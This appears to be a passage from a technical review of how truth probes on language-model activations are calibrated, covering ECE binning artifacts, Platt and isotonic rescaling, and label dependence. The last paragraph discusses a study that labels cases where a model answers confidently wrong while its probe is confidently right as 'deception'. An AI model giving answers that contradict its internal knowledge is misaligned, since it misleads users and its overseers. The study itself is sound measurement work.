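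Binning can also mask errors, because errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin. For example, a very underconfident probe might score half the items at 0.51, with 80% of them true, and the other half at 0.49, with 20% of them true. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.29. With fifteen, both fall in the middle bin, where the average score and the share of true items are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero. Rescaled scores can therefore look better calibrated than they are. *VOLTA* (2026) describes a 2019 evaluation that found Platt and temperature scaling less calibrated than reported.

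Radharapu and colleagues rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. To compute it, they sort the items by score, keep a running total of the weighted differences between label and score, and take the distance between the total's highest and lowest values. They consider it more stable than the ECE. It still depends on the sample, and their version gives more weight to high scores.

The calibrator is also an estimate. Under the Gaussian model with an AUROC of 0.775, the average of the medical probes, a Platt fit on 100 independent items has a standard error of about a quarter of the slope. If the slope is off by that much, an item whose correct probability is 0.80 gets 0.74 or 0.85. This error is modest compared with a fivefold excess in the logits, which explains why even a small calibration set helped so much. Isotonic regression needs more data. Hossain, Saha and colleagues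 (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, fitted it to probes that detect when a language model prefers an outdated fact. For one model they had only 19 positive calibration examples, and they call that fit high-variance.

Researchers with few labels can use cross-fitting, as *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* does. It divides the items into ten parts and scores each part with a calibrator fitted on the other nine. Fitting the calibrator on the probe's own training scores would not work, because on separable data the fitted slope would be infinite. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* uses a support vector machine probe, which outputs no probabilities, so it obtains them by Platt scaling with cross-validation inside the training data.

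### What rescaling leaves uncorrected

A probe with a low ECE can also rank items poorly. The probes of Hossain and colleagues had an ECE below 0.02 after isotonic regression, but their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, near chance. Only 2% to 7% of the test items were positive, so scores close to that base rate were enough for a low ECE.

Rescaling also applies one correction to all items. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) argues that ordinary Platt scaling assumes calibration errors are uniform across a task, and proposes separate fits for clusters of similar items. The medical data suggest that this could matter for truth probes, since AUROC pooled over models and styles ranged from 0.71 for rheumatology to 0.86 for nephrology. If activations vary equally along the probe's direction in both specialties, the Gaussian model implies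 that nephrology needs a slope about twice as large as rheumatology does. One shared slope would make the probe overconfident in rheumatology and underconfident in nephrology, though its overall calibration could look perfect. Separate fits need enough labels in every cluster, which studies with 100 calibration items don't have.

### Whether rescaling makes sharpness harmless

A probe's raw sharpness arguably matters little for flagging errors in a steady stream of similar questions. Platt scaling fits only two parameters, leaves the ranking unchanged, and needs few labels compared with training the probe. In the medical study, it removed most of the measurable miscalibration in the style the probe was trained on.

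However, even for the same language model and activation, the rescaled score depends on the labeled items used for calibration. If half of these items are true, an activation on the boundary might get a score of 0.5. If 80% are true and nothing else changes, the offset rises by ln 4 and the same activation gets 0.8. The choice of wrong answers also affects the slope. Under the Gaussian model, doubling the distance between the wrong answers and the true ones doubles the slope, which raises a score of 0.73 to 0.88.

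*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tests four kinds of calibrator on activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, here about a secret word. On a random split of the data, the calibrators brought the ECE of nearly every confidence score close to zero, including the least informative ones, because a calibrator learns from labels as well as from the score. Calibration was harder when the calibrators were fitted on ten of the twenty secret words and tested on the other ten, since the difficulty of one word does not fully carry over to another. The medical probes have a related problem. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated true from false was 0.64 in the textbook style, 1.00 in clinical notes and 0.04 in colloquial language, so an offset fitted on one style would be wrong for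 the others.

Rescaling also can't help readers of papers that publish only conclusions drawn from raw scores, and some conclusions depend entirely on the scale. Khandale (2026), in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*, examined a common estimate of the lowest achievable error rate, which averages the smaller of the score and 1 − score. Changing the temperature alone can move this estimate to any value between 0 and 0.5. On eight image-classification tasks, the estimate varied by factors of 56 to 980 while the classifier's actual error stayed constant.

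The same problem affects claims about what language models know. Liu and colleagues sorted the cases in which a probe and the model's own answer disagree. When the model is confidently wrong, they call the case confabulation if the probe is unsure and "deception" (their quotation marks) if the probe is confidently right. They concluded that confident contradictions are rare on two of their three datasets. A probe with the same direction and a weight vector five times as long would have moved many cases from confabulation to "deception" without changing any true-or-false classification. Their probes were well calibrated, so the scale behind the count is defensible, but it comes from the labels of those datasets.
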